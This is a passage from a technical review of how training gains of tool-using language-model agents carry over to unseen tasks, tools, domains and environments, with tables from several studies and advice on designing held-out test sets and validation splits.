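None of these studies compares two datasets that differ only in where their tools come from. The datasets also differ in size, which matters because Li and colleagues found that τ²-bench scores improved as they added more of Simia's conversations. The number of conversations can be a misleading measure of size, since GEM's 10,000 conversations contain about 163,000 tool calls, while APIGen-MT's 5,000 contain roughly 35,000.

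The teacher, meaning the model that wrote the conversations or played the agent in them, matters at least as much. GPT-4o played the agent for APIGen-MT, while GLM-4.6 wrote GEM's conversations. Li and colleagues compared two teachers by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15,000 Simia conversations from each. Qwen scored 30% in airline and 40.2% in retail with GPT-5 as the teacher, and 20% and 28.7% with o4-mini. These differences are about as large as some of the gaps between in-domain and out-of-domain data.

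Models trained on the same conversations can score very differently depending on how those conversations are weighted. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B twice on identical data, changing only the weight each conversation received. The model scored 52.5% on τ²-bench when conversations that the software had split into many training examples counted for more, and 74.2% when every conversation counted equally. Each figure comes from a single run.

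Prompt format affects the telecom and BFCL comparisons most. Hu and colleagues tested each public model with its own prompts and style of tool call, which is fair to models that expect a particular format. However, plain Qwen3-8B and the Simia model therefore received different instructions, so part of the difference between them may come from the prompts.

Training can also raise a score by fixing how a model writes its replies. Qwen3-8B scored 2% on OfficeBench before training, which Li and colleagues attribute to extremely long and repetitive reasoning. After training on simulated office tasks it scored 44%, and some of that gain must have come from learning to end its reasoning.

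## How far reinforcement-learning gains carry to other environments

Most models in the customer-service experiments learned through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Lv and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning (RL) agent usually handled tool changes within one sandbox better than their SFT agent. Moving to a different environment is a bigger change, because the tasks, tools, rules and feedback all differ at once.

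### Training in one environment, testing in five

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used five text environments in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* Two are WebShop and the household simulator ALFWorld. In the other three, the agent answers questions with a search engine (SearchQA), crafts items from the game Minecraft (TextCraft), or moves around a grid to follow instructions such as "go to the yellow ball" (BabyAI).

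The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in each environment, using group relative policy optimisation with eight attempts per task. The training sets ranged from 444 tasks in TextCraft to 4,000 in SearchQA. They then tested every agent in all five environments, using 90 to 400 tasks per environment, and averaged its score over eight attempts at each task. WebShop and BabyAI give partial credit, while the other three score each attempt as a success or a failure.

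The table shows how many points the 7B model gained or lost in each test. Bold marks the environment where it trained.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Mean outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
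| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** | −3.2 |
| Mean of agents trained elsewhere | +3.9 | −0.1 | +4.2 | −1.4 | +10.6 | +3.4 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model's average gains were 50.7 and 3.3 points.

Harder outside tests cannot explain this gap, because every environment counts equally in both averages. WebShop, for example, is the inside test for one agent and an outside test for the other four. A developer who used the 7B model's gain in its training environment to predict its gain in another would have overestimated it by 38 points on average.

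Of the 20 results from outside the training environment, 15 are positive, but BabyAI accounts for about 60% of the total gain. Excluding tests on BabyAI would lower the average gain to 1.7 points. Changes of two or three points in a single test could also be due to chance.

Training in one environment sometimes sharply lowered a model's score in another. After training in BabyAI, the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues point out that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step. They think the agent came to depend on this list and then struggled to produce valid actions in environments without one. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, while lowering its ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 4.5. Dependence on the list may be part of the explanation, but it does not predict in which environment scores will fall.

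### Harder tasks in the same environment

Within a single environment, the gains carried over very well to harder tasks. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how well the untrained 7B model did on them. When they trained that model on only the easy WebShop tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

Training on easy tasks raised the 7B model's score on hard tasks by an average of 39.7 points across the five environments, almost nine-tenths of the 45.0-point gain from training on hard tasks. Training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

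Training in one environment brought these agents little benefit in the others, yet they would have passed a test that a developer might reasonably consider demanding, one where every hard task is held back from training. The hard tasks required longer exploration than the easy ones but had the same commands, feedback and rules.

### What predicts transfer

Xi and colleagues suggest similarity between environments as one explanation for why gains carry over. The largest gain in an environment the agent had not trained in, 18.5 points, came from training in SearchQA and testing in WebShop, both of which involve searching. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and chose an item from the wrong category. The agent trained in SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right product. However, training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score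 by only 2.1 points, so similarity alone does not guarantee a large gain.

Their other explanation is that transfer depends on what the new environment requires. Agents transferred more easily to TextCraft and BabyAI, which require little background knowledge. They did worse in SearchQA and ALFWorld, which have strict rules about valid actions and give little feedback. ALFWorld responds to every invalid action with "Nothing happens", which doesn't help an agent correct its mistake.

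Xi and colleagues classify the environments by five properties, including how strictly they check actions, whether they give partial credit and whether they require world knowledge. These properties do not fully explain the results. TextCraft and ALFWorld match on all five, yet agents trained elsewhere gained an average of 4.2 points in TextCraft and lost 1.4 in ALFWorld. TextCraft's more informative error messages might explain the difference, but with only five environments, the causes are hard to separate.

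### Adding a second environment

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, covering all 20 ordered pairs. It usually did about as well in the second environment as if it had been trained only there, and lost only two points on average in the first. After training in WebShop and then TextCraft, for example, it scored 86.3 in WebShop and 82.5 in TextCraft, compared with 86.5 for an agent trained only in WebShop and 80.9 for one trained only in TextCraft.

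Training in a second environment improved performance only slightly in the three that remained unseen. Averaged over all 20 pairs, the gain in unseen environments was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in one environment. Most of the benefit of adding a second environment was therefore limited to that environment.

The order of the training environments also mattered. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score of 40.6, but the reverse order gave 25.0. The researchers suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a better starting point.

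Gains from transfer were also easier to lose than gains from direct practice. An agent trained in ALFWorld scored 72.9 in BabyAI, where it had not trained, but its BabyAI score dropped to 49.7 after further training in WebShop. No agent lost more than about nine points in an environment where it had trained.

Agents trained in all five environments, either in sequence or mixed together, scored well in all of them. One model can therefore learn all five, but these results don't show how well it would do in a new environment, because all five were used in training.

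### From office tasks to outside benchmarks

The Qwen2.5 models are small by current standards. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI trained a much larger model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on their 363 office tasks. A typical successful attempt takes 30 to 40 turns and may combine a browser, a spreadsheet reader and a calendar. The tools run on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools.

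The untrained model succeeded too rarely to learn from its own attempts, so it first imitated 3,000 high-scoring trajectories from another model, Kimi K2.6. It then practised the same tasks with RL. The table compares its success rates, in percent, before imitation and after RL, so any gains reflect both stages.

| Test | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks from the same collection | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
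| Toolathlon (long tasks across many applications) | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| τ²-bench | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
| BFCL version 4 | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 |

The average outside gain was 5.4 points, less than a third of the gain on the 40 held-out tasks.

The largest outside gain was on Toolathlon, which has the best-documented overlap with the training data. Mehta and colleagues modelled their collection on Toolathlon and reused some of its servers and tool schemas, but none of its tasks or graders. They also considered Toolathlon scores when choosing which family of models to train and which model to imitate. In its post about the project, Surge AI calls the collection "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon" but describes the benchmark as disjoint from the training set.

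If familiar tools help, they should help most on Toolathlon, so the result is consistent with an effect of overlap. But Toolathlon and the training tasks also both require long work across several applications, which could explain the gain instead. The difference between the gains on Toolathlon and SWE-Bench Pro could also be due to chance. Toolathlon has 108 tasks, according to *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), an earlier study from the same company, so its gain has a standard error of about six points. That is too large to be confident that the model gained more on Toolathlon than on SWE-Bench Pro. Renaming Toolathlon's tools and retesting both versions of the model would help separate these explanations.

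SWE-Bench Pro provides better evidence of transfer because the training collection contained no software-engineering tasks. The gain of 5.8 points across 731 tasks is about 2.6 standard errors, so the choice of tasks probably does not explain it. The model also ran a formal test in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%, and checking work before finishing is useful whatever the tools are called. It added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416.

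Some of the improvement may come from the model being more likely to keep working. During training, an attempt that met fewer than half of the grading criteria could still earn a reward of up to 0.40 for calling tools, using a variety of them and finishing normally. In an earlier evaluation, the model's success rate on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from zero to 16.5%. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because the model tried to complete the work more often.

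All of these results come from a single training run. Performance got worse when the researchers continued RL for a second and third pass over the same tasks. Surge AI sells training data and environments, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the gains transfer.

In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, the company's researchers trained a model in a simulated customer-support environment and found gains of 7.4% on τ²-bench's retail tasks and 4.5% on BFCL's parallel calls. The retail tasks also involve customer support, so the 7.4% gain shows transfer between two fairly similar environments.

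### From half of BFCL to other tools

*SEAL* compares two kinds of RL on the same 400 multi-turn tasks from BFCL version 3. One is plain RL, in which the agent learns only whether it succeeded. In the other, a program uses fixed rules to identify what went wrong at each turn, adds hints to the agent's later training attempts, and adjusts how much each attempt affects the model. The hints do not reveal answers, and the researchers remove them before testing.

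The table shows gains in percentage points on the other 400 tasks from version 3, on the web-search and memory tasks from version 4, and on τ²-bench.

| Model and training | BFCL version 3 | BFCL version 4 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, plain RL | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, *SEAL* | 8.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain RL | 16.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, *SEAL* | 26.3 | 3.5 | 4.7 |

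With plain RL, the 7B model gained almost five times as many points as the 3B model on version 3, but both gained only about one point on each outside benchmark. Most of the larger model's extra improvement was therefore limited to the kind of task it was trained on.

The *SEAL* method produced larger gains than plain RL both inside and outside the training environment. In τ²-bench's retail domain, the 7B model's score rose from 16.7% to 26.3% with SEAL and to 19.3% with plain RL. The agent may have learned habits that work with many tools, such as looking up missing information after an error instead of giving up. However, each result comes from one training run, and scores outside the training environment are still low. On web search, for instance, the 7B model improved from 6.5% to 9.5%.

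### Training in hundreds of synthetic environments

A developer can also avoid relying on one benchmark's tools by generating many new environments. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model*, used GPT-5 to create 1,000 environments in areas such as shopping, finance and travel, with an average of 35 tools each. For each one, GPT-5 first wrote a scenario and ten tasks, then the database, the tools and the code to check the results.

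The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 with RL in 526 of these environments and tested them on BFCL version 3, τ²-bench and MCP-Universe, a benchmark of real online tools. Average scores across the three sizes rose by 10.2 points on BFCL, 5.4 on τ²-bench and 3.0 on MCP-Universe. The table compares the 8B model with a version trained on EnvScaler, another set of synthetic environments.

| Training of the 8B model | BFCL overall | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
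|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 43.9 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| *Agent World Model* | 65.9 | 45.0 | 33.5 | 11.2 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 45.0 | 39.4 | 5.6 |

EnvScaler produced the best score on τ²-bench but made the model worse overall on the other two benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because its developers built its 191 environments from existing task sets that may overlap with τ²-bench. They have not shown any overlap, and EnvScaler competes with their own method. The possible overlap is still worth checking, because a developer who tested only on τ²-bench would choose EnvScaler.

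Some of the gains from *Agent World Model* may also come from familiarity with the interface. The synthetic environments deliver their tools through MCP, and Wang and colleagues converted the test benchmarks to MCP as well, so the trained model had already practised calling tools this way, though with different tools. Its reward also penalised badly formatted calls. This might help explain why the 8B model gained 14 to 21 points on BFCL's single-turn tests but only about one on the multi-turn tasks, where writing a valid call is a smaller part of the work.

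Training in several environments did not always improve performance on the outside benchmarks. With only ten environments, the 4B model became much worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. It improved substantially with 100 environments and further with 526.

### Reports from large laboratories

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a similar approach at a much larger scale. An AI agent collected data for each environment, wrote tools for it, and created tasks along with programs to check the answers. The agent gradually made the tasks harder, and the researchers discarded any that their model could not solve in 100 attempts. This left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. They made up about 5% of the tasks in the model's agent training, and most of the rest involved search or code.

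DeepSeek trained one version of the model with RL on the synthetic tasks alone to measure what they contributed. That version improved substantially on τ²-bench and two MCP benchmarks, while an earlier model whose RL covered only search and code did not. These results suggest that gains from RL can carry over to unfamiliar tools, but the choice of training tasks matters more than their number.

DeepSeek states that the model did not encounter the benchmarks' environments or tools during RL, but this doesn't rule out earlier exposure in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. The report shows the gains only in a graph, and the two models it compares differed in more than their RL tasks.

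Other laboratories combine many kinds of training, which makes the source of any gain harder to identify. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, lists 120,000 coding tasks, 150,000 search tasks and 50,000 general tool-use tasks in synthetic environments. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) credits training across many domains with producing generalisable skills, and describes adding simulated faults to the environments to make the agent more robust.

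Xiaomi's more recent report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), states that varying both the tasks and the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) improves generalisation. The company spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model, whose score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6. But the RL included coding, so this is a gain on new tasks in a trained domain. The report's other headline benchmarks, which cover general workflows, visual tasks and cybersecurity, also measure gains on new tasks in trained domains.

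Outside researchers usually cannot check these models for overlap. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that the developers of several leading models rely on synthetic data to train agents but do not release the data or explain in detail how they made it. Xiaomi has disclosed more than most developers by publishing some of the training environments for *MiMo-V2.6*.

### Mostly local, with some transfer

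The five-environment study provides the strongest evidence that most of the gain is limited to the training environment, because it uses the same tests for agents trained in the test environment and agents trained elsewhere. On average, those trained elsewhere gained less than a tenth as much. The other studies support the same conclusion less directly.

The smaller gains in other environments are still hard to attribute to chance or overlap. Xi and colleagues found them in most of the environment pairs they tested, and they also appear on software tasks after training that included no software tasks. The gains may come from search strategies and the habit of testing one's work, which could carry over because they do not depend on particular tool names.

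The size of a model's gain in its training environment is a poor predictor of its gain in other environments. In the studies that tested both, average gains ranged from 3.5 to 51 points in the training environment and from about 1 to 5.5 points in other environments. The 3B model trained by Xi and colleagues had the largest gain in its training environment, but it gained fewer points in other environments than the office-trained model, whose gain in its own training environment was about a third as large.

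## Held-out tasks, tools, domains and environments

Researchers have built tests that keep individual tasks or tools, whole subject areas, or entire environments out of training. The more a test holds out, the less an agent can raise its score with habits specific to its training environment.

### New tasks in a known environment

τ²-bench has an official split by task. Each domain has a training set and a test set, according to *tau2 bench*, a copy of the benchmark's code page. Hu and colleagues, who used this split, call it example-level separation and warn that related tool behaviour may occur on both sides.

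The benchmark also has a "base" set containing every task. According to the code page, people who are only evaluating an agent should use this set so that their results can be compared with earlier ones. Using it would be a mistake for an agent trained on the official training tasks, because the set includes those tasks. The airline test set has 20 of the domain's 50 tasks, so the agent could have trained on up to 30 of the tasks in the base set. An agent that solved 90% of those 30 and half of the other 20 would score 74% on the base set, 24 points above its score on new tasks.

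A random split can also put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Researchers met this problem earlier in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into a database query. "Which flights go from Boston to Denver?" and "Which flights go from Dallas to Miami?" need the same query with different city names. If one question is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a system can recall the query and fill in the cities. Splitting by query template instead of by question puts both in the same set, so every test question needs a query with a structure that wasn't in the training set.

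*AdaptAgent* (2024) found similar pairs in Mind2Web, a dataset of tasks on real websites. It measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of distinct words they share divided by the number that appear in either. "Book a flight from Boston to Denver" and "Book a flight from Boston to Miami" share six of eight words, which gives 0.75. *AdaptAgent* pooled the training tasks with the test tasks from the same websites, then built a new test set from the tasks that least resembled any other on their site. This removes obvious copies but could miss tasks that describe the same procedure in different words.

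A developer can also hold out the records. *SENTINEL* (2026) trains a model with RL in τ²-bench's retail domain, but with different users, orders and products from those in the test. This removes any advantage from remembered IDs, but the schemas and policy stay the same.

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) studied how many training tasks an agent needs before it can handle new ones from the same source. They used Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels a program generates at random. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and tested them on other levels of the same game. In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much worse on the new levels, and closing the gap between training and new levels took as many as 10,000 training levels. For routine use, Cobbe and colleagues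 recommend training on 500 levels, roughly the number at which agents begin to cope with new ones.

In another experiment, the agents played the same levels in the same order every time. They became competent at the first several, but a test on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Procgen agents learn from screen images and start with no knowledge, so these numbers do not apply directly to language models, but they do show that an agent can master hundreds of tasks and still do poorly on other tasks from the same environment.

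Splitting by task is still common. *EnvHarness* trains on some tasks and tests on others in each of the five benchmarks it uses. For WebArena, which contains copies of six websites, it trains on 20 tasks from each subdomain and tests on the rest.

### New combinations of known tools

A stricter test uses familiar tools in combinations that training did not include. GDPevo does this with company rules, introducing them separately in training tasks and combining them in test tasks. An agent cannot succeed by replaying one remembered sequence, but its training covered every rule and tool it needs.

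The phone-support domain in τ²-bench would suit this design because its tasks consist of separate faults. Barres and colleagues selected 114 of the 2,285 generated tasks for the benchmark. Of these, 72 contain two to four faults and 42 contain five to nine. A developer could train on the tasks with fewer faults and test on those with more.

However, longer tasks are harder for any agent. The success rates of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini fell close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions, so a low score on the long tasks would not show that the agent had only memorised the short ones. Holding out particular pairs of faults would be better. For example, training could include phones in airplane mode and phones with roaming disabled, but never a phone with both problems. The test tasks could then be as long as the training tasks.

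### New tools

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built an early large-scale test with tools not seen in training. They collected 3,451 tools, with 16,464 functions in total, from RapidAPI, a marketplace for online services. ChatGPT wrote requests that needed these functions, then searched for ways to fulfil them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ChatGPT's successful solutions to produce ToolLLaMA.

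RapidAPI sorts its tools into 49 categories, such as weather and sports, which allowed the researchers to hold out progressively more:

- The unseen-instruction test has new requests for tools that appeared in training.
- The unseen-tool test has new tools from a category that appeared in training.
- The unseen-category test has new tools from a category that did not appear in training.

Qin and colleagues used all three tests for requests that need a single tool. For requests that combine tools from one category, they used only the unseen-instruction and unseen-category tests, because the training requests already mixed different tools from the same category. They used only the unseen-instruction test for requests that combine tools from RapidAPI's "collections", which group services with similar purposes and can cut across categories.

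The table gives the percentage of requests each model completed in 2023. Both models could explore several solution paths and back out of bad ones.

| Request | Held out | ToolLLaMA | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | Instruction | 57.0 | 54.5 |
| One tool | Tool | 61.0 | 65.0 |
| One tool | Category | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| Several tools, same category | Instruction | 77.0 | 75.0 |
| Several tools, same category | Category | 77.0 | 71.5 |
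| Several tools, same collection | Instruction | 66.0 | 62.0 |

ToolLLaMA did no worse with new tools than with known ones, possibly because it had little chance to memorise any tool during training. Its dataset contains about 470,000 calls, or 29 per function on average, while the APIGen-MT data have more than 1,000 per tool.

The unseen-category test removes any advantage from knowing a tool's name or behaviour, but much else stays the same. The documentation comes from the same marketplace, and ToolLLaMA always replies with a thought, a function name and its parameters. In this comparison, the prompt also listed the right functions for each request, so the models did not have to find them. ChatGPT wrote the requests and the training solutions and also judged the answers, so a model that imitated its style could have had an advantage. (The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.1% of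 pass decisions.)

The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the dataset, ToolBench, to test generalisation, as in *ToolOmni* (2026).

AppWorld holds out whole apps for one of its two test sets. It simulates nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail and Spotify, and about 100 fictitious people who use them. The agent writes Python code that calls the apps' 457 functions. According to *ProST* (2025), which trains small models to work as a team, the 750 tasks are split into 105 for training, 60 for validation, 168 for a normal test and 417 for a "challenge" test with unseen apps and functions. *Position* (2026), which argues for agents that keep evolving after deployment, also uses AppWorld and says the challenge tasks require functions from apps that appear only at test time.

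In AppWorld's challenge test, an agent cannot rely on remembered calls to the new app. It can still benefit from practice with the coding environment, and a two-app task may combine a new app with a familiar one. Comparing an agent's gains over its untrained model on the normal and challenge tests would show how much the agent depends on familiar apps.

### New domains

A new domain changes the subject matter and rules along with the tools. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, collected 2,350 tasks from real websites in travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service. They trained models on 1,009 tasks and divided the rest into three tests:

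- The cross-task test has 252 new tasks on websites that appeared in training.
- The cross-website test has 177 tasks on new websites from domains that appeared in training.
- The cross-domain test has 912 tasks from information and service, which the researchers left out of training entirely.

The models worked from saved copies of web pages. At each step, a model received the correct history and had to choose an element on the page and what to do with it. The table gives the percentage of steps each model got right. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL on the training tasks, but gave the GPT models only three examples in the prompt.

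| Model | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned | 52.0 | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 (50 tasks per test) | 36.2 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4 | 16.2 | 18.6 |

The fine-tuned model lost 13 points on new websites, but no more when the domain was new too. Deng and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty comes from differences in how websites look and work. A test that held out only the domain and kept the same website software might therefore miss most of the loss.

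GPT-4 also lost six points on new websites and GPT-3.5 lost one, so the new sites may have been slightly harder for every model. Few models of that period could finish a whole task. Flan-T5-XL completed 5.2% of tasks in the cross-task test and 2.9% in the cross-domain test. Researchers still use the three tests, for example in *Learning to Learn from Multimodal Experience* (2026).

Even in the cross-domain test, the model uses the same basic actions on every site (clicking, typing and selecting an option), and the task descriptions come from the same group of annotators. Learning this format can therefore raise a model's score.

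τ-trait extends the customer service benchmark τ-bench with less predictable simulated customers and two new domains, telecom and telehealth. *CAST* (2026), a study of training with critiques, lists 120 tasks in retail, 60 in airline, 18 in telecom and 20 in telehealth. An agent trained only in retail and airline could be tested on telecom and telehealth as held-out domains. But with so few tasks, the standard error in each new domain would be about 11 or 12 percentage points for an agent that solves half of them.

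### New environments and benchmarks built by others

Moving to another environment can also change the action format, the feedback and the grader. Xi and colleagues trained agents in one text environment and tested them in four others. WebShop's developers tested their shopping agent on real websites such as amazon.com, according to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024), a critique of how researchers evaluate agents. An agent that had learned only where WebShop puts its buttons would fail on those sites. The tasks still involved buying products, so this test would not show whether the agent could do other work.

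If the same developer builds both environments, they may have unintended similarities, such as the wording of error messages or the way a simulated customer answers questions. Using a benchmark from another team removes most of these. Qin and colleagues tested ToolLLaMA on APIBench, a Berkeley benchmark in which models write calls to machine-learning libraries. They had not trained ToolLLaMA on any of APIBench's functions or instructions.

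When the prompt included the right function's documentation, ToolLLaMA wrote a correct call 86% to 89% of the time, depending on the library. Gorilla, which was trained on APIBench, did so 89% to 94% of the time. ToolLLaMA could evidently write calls from unfamiliar documentation, but the comparison leaves out Llama 2 without tool-use training, so it does not show how much the training helped.

An outside benchmark may not be a clean test, because the agent's developer may have chosen the training data or base model with that benchmark in mind, and public tasks can end up in a model's pretraining text. Kapoor and colleagues advise benchmark developers to consider keeping their test sets secret.

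### Matching the holdout to the claim

Kapoor and colleagues propose the principle that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out set should differ from the training set. They distinguish four levels of generality and classify 17 benchmarks by the level each seems to aim for.

| Intended generality | What to hold out | Benchmarks with a suitable holdout |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions | Examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
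| One task under changing conditions | Examples of a different kind | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in a field, such as web browsing or tool use | Tasks | 1 of 8 |
| Many fields | Whole fields | 0 of 2 |

Kapoor and colleagues define "task" and "field" (which they call a domain) broadly, so that booking flights is a single task and all web browsing is a single field. By these definitions, Mind2Web's cross-domain test holds out tasks rather than fields. Mind2Web was the only one of the eight benchmarks in the third row that met the standard. ALFWorld, also in that row, fell short because its "unseen" rooms involve the same six types of chore as training. Kapoor and colleagues suggest holding out some of those types.

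Five of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable holdout, five had one that was too narrow and seven had none. τ-bench was among the seven, although its developers planned to add new domains. The researchers often had to guess how general a benchmark was meant to be, so another team might classify some of them differently.

The count dates from July 2024. τ²-bench has since added training and test splits in every domain, but these splits separate only tasks in the ordinary sense. By the same standard, results on them would support a claim about new requests to the same shop, but not about tool use in general.

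The best-scoring agent on WebArena in 2024, STeP, shows how a missing holdout can mislead. It solved 35.8% of the tasks, over ten points more than its nearest rival, using routines that its developers had written for those tasks. For example, to open someone's profile on the copy of Reddit, it added "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address. This would stop working if the site changed its addresses, and it would be useless on most other sites. The approach made sense for STeP's developers, who had set out to solve a fixed set of known tasks. But a reader looking for a good general web agent could easily have misread the leaderboard, and a test on new websites would have shown the difference between STeP and such an agent.

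Agent developers also use the word "generalisable" inconsistently. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, found that some studies call an agent generalisable because it can handle objects in different rooms, and others because it can use websites for travel and shopping. They propose that developers state where in a hierarchy an agent works, such as "web-based domain, travel, ticket booking".

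### Choosing a model by its held-out score

Developers usually save several versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and keep the best one. If they choose it by its test score, that score will be too high on average, because the highest score is partly due to chance.

Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints on the same 40 tasks and reports the highest score. If each checkpoint would solve half of all possible tasks, the standard error of each score is 7.9 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest score would be about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate on average, so the developer would report roughly 62% instead of 50%. Checkpoints from the same run tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the bias is usually smaller.

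Even when a whole domain is held out of training, a developer can adapt an agent to it by using results from that domain to choose the training data. If a developer tries ten mixtures of data and keeps the one that produces the best results in a clinic's booking system, that choice adapts the agent to the clinic, even though none of the mixtures included clinic tasks.

The usual remedy is a third set of tasks, called a validation set, for making these choices. *Harness-R1* divides its tasks before collecting any trajectories, reserves 100 WebShop tasks for choosing checkpoints, and uses its 500 test tasks only for the final evaluation. *Not Every User Says It All* has 10 development tasks and 24 test tasks in τ²-bench's retail domain. It describes the 24 as "previously used", so readers know that earlier results on those tasks may have influenced the method.

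A paper that makes a claim about new domains should draw its validation tasks from a domain that is in neither the training set nor the test set. Validating on new tasks in the training domains would favour the checkpoint that performs best in those domains, which may not be the one that performs best in others.

### Many tasks from few domains

Mind2Web's cross-domain test has 912 tasks, but they come from only two top-level domains. With so many tasks, the test measures a model's performance in those two domains precisely, but it is much less informative about performance in a third, because an agent's gain can vary widely between domains.

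Let $m$ be the number of held-out domains, $\sigma_b$ the standard deviation of the true gain between domains, and $\sigma_w$ the standard error of the measured gain within one domain. If the domains are a random sample and each has the same number of tasks, the standard error of the average gain is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{m}}$$

More tasks per domain reduce $\sigma_w$ but leave $\sigma_b$ unchanged. In the five-environment study by Xi and colleagues, the 7B model's 20 gains outside its training environment had a standard deviation of about eight points, some of it due to chance. The table compares two ways of using 600 test tasks, assuming a $\sigma_b$ of eight points and success rates near 50%.

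| Test | $\sigma_w$ | Standard error of the average gain |
|---|---|---|
| One domain with 600 tasks | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Six domains with 100 tasks each | 7.1 | 4.4 |

A developer who treated the 600 tasks as independent would report a standard error of 2.9 points in both cases. That figure is correct only for claims about the domains tested.

The same problem occurs on a smaller scale within a domain. AppWorld's 750 tasks come from 250 scenarios, an average of three per scenario. If an agent misunderstands a scenario, it may fail all three, so the three tasks provide less information than three unrelated ones.

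### A design for six domains

Suppose a developer has built six tool domains (a shop, an airline, phone support, a bank, a clinic and a hotel) and wants to know how much their training method would help an agent in a seventh. Training on five domains and testing on the sixth would give only one measurement, and the result could depend heavily on which domain they left out.

Cross-validation uses the domains more fully. The developer trains the model several times from the same starting point and holds out a different part of the data each time. *TabAgent* (2026), which trains small classifiers to choose tools for an agent, divides τ²-bench tasks into five groups and tests on each in turn, keeping all recorded attempts at a task in the same group. The developer can do the same with whole domains.

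Before generating any training data, the developer reserves 100 test tasks in each of six domains. The developer splits tasks by template, so that no reserved task is a training task with the names changed. In each of six rounds, the developer trains the agent on four domains, chooses a checkpoint by its score in a fifth, and tests that checkpoint on the reserved tasks in the sixth. Every domain is used once for testing, once for validation and four times for training.

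The developer has to fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint before the first round. Otherwise, they could look at the first few results, adjust the method and rerun everything, which would let the test domains influence the training. The developer also tests the untrained model on all 600 reserved tasks.

The results below are invented. The last column gives the average gain on the same 100 tasks in the four rounds that included the domain in training.

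| Test domain | Validation domain | Untrained | Trained elsewhere | Gain when held out | Gain when trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Airline | 38% | 55% | 17 | 33 |
| Airline | Phone support | 30% | 34% | 4 | 30 |
| Phone support | Bank | 35% | 29% | −6 | 36 |
| Bank | Clinic | 33% | 41% | 8 | 29 |
| Clinic | Hotel | 40% | 52% | 12 | 31 |
| Hotel | Shop | 46% | 47% | 1 | 33 |
| **Mean** | | 37% | 43% | 6 | 32 |

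An ordinary test on new tasks would have suggested a gain of 32 points, but the average gain in a domain outside the training data is six points. Both columns use the same tasks, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the gap.

It is less certain that the method helps in new domains at all. For a claim about a seventh domain, the right sample is the six domain gains, which give a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 15 points. That interval includes zero, and it is approximate because the six rounds share much of their training data. Treating the 600 tasks as independent gives a narrower interval of about 0.5 to 11.5 points, which appears to rule out a gain of zero but doesn't support a claim about a new domain.

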